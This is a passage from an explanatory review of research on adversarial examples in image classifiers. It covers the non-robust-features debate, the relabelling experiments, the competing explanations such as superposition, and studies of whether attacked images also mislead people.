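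Standard training favors any feature that helps predict the label, even one that an attacker could easily change. If photographs contain such non-robust features, a network can become vulnerable to adversarial examples by learning real patterns in the data.

### Training a network on wrong labels

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label:

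1. They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so every bird had the target "cat".
3. They used PGD to push each image towards its target class. The L2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, or about two brightness levels per pixel value.
4. They relabelled each altered image with its target class, so a picture that still looked like a bird now had the label "cat".
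5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary test images with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad animal classes. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
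| Altered, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set keeps ImageNet's 50 images per class, a network that labels everything "dog" would score 58%.

The version with the next class as the label gives the stronger argument, which runs as follows.

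1. The perturbation is too small to change the robust features. The bird still looks like a bird.
2. Whatever visibly marks a bird therefore goes with the label "cat" in the new training set. A network that relied on it would call ordinary birds cats and get almost every test image wrong.
3. The new network nevertheless got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right.
4. Only the perturbations could have taught it the correct classes.

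So a perturbation towards "cat" must contain patterns also found in ordinary photographs of cats. The original network must have relied on those patterns too, because adding them changed its prediction.

A control experiment supports the second step. Ilyas and colleagues made the same kind of training set with an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should contain few non-robust features. A new network trained on this set classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class on the list. With perturbations from the standard network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. In that set, both the visible content and the hidden patterns fitted the training labels, and the new network mostly learned the hidden patterns.

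The random version is weaker evidence. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) points out that random labels have no connection with the visible content, so even a faint trace of a robust feature in the perturbation can help a classifier predict them. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random version, so robust features could explain a good part of the 63.3%. When trained on the other version, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so these traces don't explain the 43.7%.

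The definition also counts the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile pattern as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, but such features would not produce their result, because the attack would change only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples without useful patterns. His attack pushes one ResNet-18 towards the target class while trying to keep ten others on the correct class. It does this by lowering

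L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten and y is the correct label. Any pattern that all the networks associate with the target would raise the second term, so the attack has to look for weaknesses peculiar to f.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, using the next class as the label. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network predicted the correct class and how often it predicted the next class on ordinary test images.

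| Budget and attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity 8/255, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled f almost every time, but the new network learned nothing about the correct classes from them. It learned from the visible content instead and classified birds as cats. Even a network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations learned less from them than in the original experiment, so how much a network learns from perturbations depends on the attack and the budget.

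Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing flaws in the networks will not remove them all. They also see Nakkiran's perturbations as support for their explanation of transfer, because these neither transfer to other networks nor help a network trained on them learn the correct classes. In the original paper, they had trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the correct classes best were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the ResNet-50.

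That reply is sound, but Nakkiran's result suggests that the feature explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Within the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, nearly every image he attacked had an adversarial example that seems to use no shared feature. A network that ignored every useful non-robust feature might still have adversarial examples of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

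Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to react to the noise in individual images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

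### Whether the patterns help with other tasks

Ilyas and colleagues also made datasets that imitate the features of a chosen network. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as for x, then labelled the result with the class of x. An adversarially trained network gives a "robust dataset", and a standard network gives a "non-robust dataset". The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on ordinary test images and under L2 attacks.

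| Training | No attack | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data can thus make a network somewhat more robust, though much less than adversarial training does. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no component of standard training, such as batch normalisation, makes networks fragile on every dataset. Such a component could still contribute to fragility on ordinary photographs.

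Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether these datasets are useful beyond ordinary classification. They trained networks on them in three ways that don't use labels:

- contrastive learning, where the network matches altered versions of the same image;
- masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, where it removes noise.

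Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network had the same training on ordinary images. Across these tasks and ordinary classification, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples also transferred well between classifiers of different designs, but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different tasks. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, not real features of the images.

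The dispute is partly about the word "real". Ilyas and colleagues require only that a feature predict the label, and the experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't contradict that. An image in the non-robust dataset still looks mostly like the unrelated image it started from, and training without labels does little to make a network pick up the faint pattern that matches the label. The result does show that the patterns depend on how a network learns, which the phrase "features of the data" can hide. Li and colleagues also retested a classifier trained on the robust dataset, and its accuracy was only 12.37% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

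### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If non-robust features help with classification, giving them up should lower accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) presents a toy task in which this loss is unavoidable. Each input has one strong value, which equals the label (1 or −1) with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

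With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak value has the same sign as the label 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong value, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06 can move the weak average from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts the accuracy of the classifier that relies on it to 0.13%. The strong value only shrinks from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that relies on it stays at 95% accuracy.

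This conflict applies to every classifier. After the attack, the weak values have the same distribution as those of the opposite class. A classifier that relies on them enough to correct the strong value's errors will therefore also rely on them when the attacker has changed them. If a classifier gets a share δ of ordinary inputs wrong, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

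Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related task, in which the values for each class follow a normal distribution. If the values are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one value has means of ±1 for the two classes and a standard deviation of 1, and another has means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Their weights are 1 and 0.05/0.0004 = 125. The second value separates the classes better, but a change of 0.05 is enough to move its mean to the midpoint between them. The classifier is fragile because a change that is tiny in pixel distance can be large compared with how much the data vary in that direction.

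In their analysis, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if each variance v were larger, namely

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the attack budget. With 1/λ = 0.01, the weight on the fragile value falls from 125 to about 4, while the other weight stays close to 1.

These tasks show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but they don't show that the two conflict in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network loses only about two percentage points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is still far from 100%.

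### Noise, too little data and a tilted boundary

Other researchers trace adversarial examples to something other than useful features. The table gives a prediction that helps to tell each account apart.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | A new network can learn the correct classes from perturbations alone |
| Errors in noise | A network's error rate on noisy images predicts how close its adversarial examples are |
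| Too little data | More training images raise robust accuracy even where clean accuracy is already high |
| Tilted boundary | Perturbations follow directions in which the data hardly vary, and reducing overfitting removes them |
| Superposition | Making fewer features share the same units makes a network more robust |

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford and colleagues, connects adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes on noisy images. If a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel value, a flat decision boundary would lie 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the photograph. As with the two spheres, even a huge cut in the error rate moves the errors only a little further away, which helps explain why training on random noise did so little for Goodfellow and colleagues'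 networks. However, Ilyas and colleagues point out that this account doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) attribute adversarial vulnerability to a shortage of training images. In their theoretical model, as Ilyas and colleagues summarise it, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows as √d. A classifier fitted to very few examples also fits their random noise, which causes errors in its weights. As in the task with two spheres, these errors hardly matter on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them.

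Gowal and colleagues got better results from adversarial training by adding outside images, which fits this prediction. But the shortage of data doesn't explain the relabelling experiment. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a network could learn the target class from adversarial examples only if the attacker was so strong that no robust classifier could exist.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data. Suppose every image consists of two values. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier with weights (1, 0) has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every image. A classifier with weights (1, 10) gives every image the same score, because the second value is 0, but its boundary is 1/√101 ≈ 0.1 away. An attacker crosses this boundary mainly by changing the second value, which does not depend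 on the class.

Tanay and Griffin attribute such tilting to overfitting and recommend regularisation, which discourages needlessly large weights. Nakkiran's black and white images show that overfitting can make a network fragile. But a new network could not learn to recognise ordinary cats from perturbations along a meaningless direction, so this tilting cannot fully explain standard PGD attacks.

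### Many features in the same units

The newest of these accounts looks inside the network. A layer with n units can represent more than n features if each feature is a direction in the space of the units' values, a scheme known as superposition. With more than n directions, they cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, the layer's reading of feature j is

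aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ).

On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference between them stays small, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing the target feature alone moves its measured value by 0.1, while changing the other 100 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Small effects add up as they do in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

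*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per unit, but drew no firm conclusion about real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this packing, called superposition, may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

In one experiment, 30 toy networks learned to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dropped in a range where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones.

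Nobody can count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate on the adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. But the experiment changed robustness rather than superposition, so less superposition could be a side effect of robustness. Adversarial training may make a network drop its non-robust features, which would leave fewer features to share the units. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't alter superposition directly in a real network.

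Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. In their artificial task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This lets them check whether an attack has changed the correct answer. A linear network compresses the evidence into a layer with fewer units than classes.

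In that network, the perturbation that raises class k most against class j changes each input value in proportion to how much that value's direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this derived perturbation for 6 classes in 2 units, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. A close match is expected, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference in scores, which PGD follows closely. The transfer results are more informative. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different networks became more similar.

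Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, mostly with an artificially narrow layer before the output. Some ordinary networks already have a narrow enough final layer, such as ResNet-18, which has 512 values for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a final layer of that width could give each class its own direction. In such networks, the superposition would have to come from earlier layers or from training that leaves much of the final layer unused. Stevinson and colleagues report that weight decay can leave the layer underused in this way.

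### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these accounts can be true together because they answer different questions. The noise account describes how far away errors are, whatever caused them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the need for more data follows from the existence of non-robust features. A network that has to ignore those features gets less information from each image, so it needs more images. Superposition describes how a network stores features, some of which may be useful but fragile. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain the relabelling result, suggesting that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another.

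The two explanations conflict only if either is claimed to be the only cause. Overfitting alone cannot explain why a network trained on relabelled PGD images learns the correct classes. Nakkiran's perturbations fool a network, but a network learns nothing from training on them, so useful features cannot be the whole explanation either. Neither experiment measures how much of an ordinary network's fragility comes from each source. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described the origins of adversarial attacks as "mysterious" when they proposed their own geometric explanation.

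## Whether people are fooled too, and whether pixel distance is the right measure

If perturbations contain real patterns from other classes, people may respond to them too, even if only slightly. Benchmark scores don't account for this, because they are based on the assumption that every image within the perturbation budget keeps its original label. Since 2018, several teams have shown people altered images to test how well this assumption holds.

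### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Nobody can compute an input gradient for a person, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer from ten ImageNet networks. They attacked all ten at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image towards the edges, as the eye does. The perturbation size was 32/255, which is eight times the usual ImageNet limit and large enough for people to notice on the screen.

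Each of 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes on images shown this briefly even when the photographs are unaltered, so a small additional effect from an adversarial change can show up in their error rate.

Lower accuracy might only mean that the perturbation made the picture harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the image. The table shows how many participants were less accurate with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one.

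| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants. They report that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the flipped control.

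In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the class targeted by the perturbation more than half the time for all three pairs, which poor image quality alone can't explain. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

Elsayed and colleagues argue that these were real mistakes, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. That is mostly right, but some of the effect may come from the perturbation hiding detail in the image. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time on the cat and dog images, the error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

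### Pairs of images with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with about 100 people for each choice of classes. Two altered versions of the same photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose one.

In the most informative version of the experiment, both images might show the same omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked which image looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and more like a truck in others. A participant who always picked the cleaner image would give the same answer to both questions and so score at chance on average. People chose the image perturbed towards the class in question 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

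At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose it on 52% of trials. A network that the attackers had not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%.

A choice rate of 52% is a much weaker effect than misclassification. Both pictures show the same omelette, so even a very weak signal can affect which one people choose. If people picked up the signal on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, they would choose the expected image on 4% + 48% = 52% of trials, and none of them would have to believe that the omelette was a cat. To cause an error in ordinary classification, the perturbation has to outweigh everything else in the picture, and people made few errors of that kind even at 16/255. A network under attack, by contrast, often gives the wrong class a score close to 1.

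The bias is statistically reliable because hundreds of people took part, but that doesn't mean it is large. The bias is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns, but not that they share the same weakness.

Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that much of this agreement came from educated guesses, which people could make using cues such as colour and the short list of options. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because its two pictures are nearly identical.

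### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks have a far larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They made the perturbations with versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their amount of adversarial training.

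With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations generated from a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network hardly affected people's choices, and neither did random noise. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget did not make people report that category.

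This fits the account of features by Ilyas and colleagues. An attack can fool a standard network by changing only non-robust features, but to fool a robust network it has to change something that also matters to people. The match between robust networks and people is not exact, since people needed a perturbation about twice as large for the same disruption.

An L2 size of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. But it averages about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, and it is five times the largest L2 change that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. Only at a size of about 9, which also exceeds that budget, did targeted perturbations begin to have a clear effect, raising the chosen category above 10% of answers. So the experiment does not show that the ImageNet benchmark mislabels its attacked images.

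It is unclear what counts as fooling a person. Elsayed and colleagues could compare hurried viewers with unhurried ones, but Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. If most people keep seeing a bird in what was originally a picture of a dog, we could say either that the attack fooled them or that the picture now shows a bird. Because people supply the labels, there is no obvious way to decide between the two. Either way, the original label no longer describes what people see, so a network that changes its answer has not clearly made a mistake.

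### Attacked CIFAR-10 images that people misread

On CIFAR-10, this problem appears within the standard budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, rating their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

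The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, and the picture often showed a clear example of the wrong class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

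To estimate human performance on the whole test set of 10,000 images, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. On the other 2,629, the three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers. Together these give an estimated human accuracy of about 90.46%, close to the ceiling that their scaling laws predicted for networks.

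The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.5 points. The three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, so they misread some originals too. Those errors account for three or four of the 9.5 points, depending on whether the 25% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. They may account for more, because the three people saw the originals after the attacked versions and could have remembered the images.

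The human benchmark is also weak because it relies on three raters from the team that built the network. They knew the research, and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. The finding that some attacked images have lost their original class is much better supported than the 90% figure.

Further evidence for this is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 on a CIFAR-100 defence "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. A lecture audience agreed with the attacker's label when choosing from a short list of classes. Nobody has repeated the CIFAR-10 study with a large group of independent raters.

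### Digits that change while the network's answer stays the same

A network can also keep the same label for an image after the correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such cases on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each test digit, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test image to look more like it while staying within the limit on pixel changes. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

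Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| L-infinity budget | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When changes within a budget of 0.3 led people to read a digit differently, an undefended network agreed with the new reading 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from only about 20 digits, but Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of budgets and found that those trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often.

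They also tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even on altered digits that people would label differently.

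The threshold trick described earlier shows how this can happen. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke at a brightness of 0.4 and fade an old one to 0.6. Rounding every pixel at 0.5 undoes both changes, regardless of which digit people now see.

MNIST also contains patterns that are robust and useful but have little to do with the shape of a digit. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't affect it. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. Training on shifted and rotated digits made networks agree with people more often, though networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

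Changes within a budget of 0.3 made people read at least 21% of the sampled digits differently. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore score no more than about 79% on the usual benchmark. The network with a verified score of 93.32% must keep its original answer on at least 14% of digits even after a change that alters what people read (21% minus the 6.68% not covered by the proof). These figures are approximate because the sample had only 100 digits, but it is hard for a classifier to score above 90% without disagreeing with people on some changed digits.

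### Why no pixel budget fits every image

A smaller budget only partly helps. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A network robust to every change of this size will label the pineapple a goldfinch, but one robust only to smaller changes may misclassify the photograph after a harmless change of this size. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because painting over a small object changes few pixels.

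L-infinity distance has a similar problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain.

People can also recognise images after very large pixel changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes with geometric masks over them. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks often fell sharply, starting at the easy level.

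A better distance might put every picture of a cat closer to other pictures of cats than to pictures of anything else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

Pixel budgets remain useful when they are small enough that people clearly see no difference. If changing pixels by about one brightness level makes an ImageNet network give the wrong answer, the original label is still correct and the error is the network's. As the budget grows, high accuracy under attack becomes weaker evidence of robustness, because the network may be keeping labels that no longer fit the altered images.

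### Reading a robust accuracy of 75%

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, slightly above the current record. It correctly classifies 7,500 of the 10,000 test images under every attack tried, but a better attack could lower that number.

Some of the 2,500 attacked images that the network misclassified probably no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues found this for 727 of the 2,629 images in their study. At the same rate, about 690 of the 2,500 would be invalid, and leaving them out would raise the score from 75% to 80.6% (7,500/9,310). The same correction raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' own network from 73.71% to 79.49%.

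That correction covers only the images the network got wrong. Some of the 7,500 images counted as robust may have an allowed change that alters what people see but not the network's answer. If this were true of 5% of them, the network would agree with people under every allowed change on only 7,125 images, or 71.25%. The 5% is illustrative, because no study has measured this share on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack can't find such images, because it searches only for changes that alter the network's answer.

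A network that scores 75% may therefore fail on some images that people would also get wrong, and some of its answers counted as correct may differ from people's. Near the top of the ranking, a gain of one or two points could come from better recognition or from a network that changes its answer too rarely. Comparisons with standard networks are much safer, because their accuracy at this budget is about zero and invalid images can explain only a small part of their errors.

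### Robust networks and people outside the budget

Robust accuracy is also a poor guide to how networks classify images that are not close to a test photograph. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks disagreed. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's inputs until, for instance, one network favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

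The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at them, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks' chance-level scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because each picture was aimed at two networks and exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. One network could still have scored well above the others, but none did.

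The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were made by searching for images on which robust networks disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's robust accuracy and its agreement with people, but with 17 networks they could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near the training images, so there is no strong reason to expect a few more points of robust accuracy to bring its decision boundaries elsewhere closer to people's.
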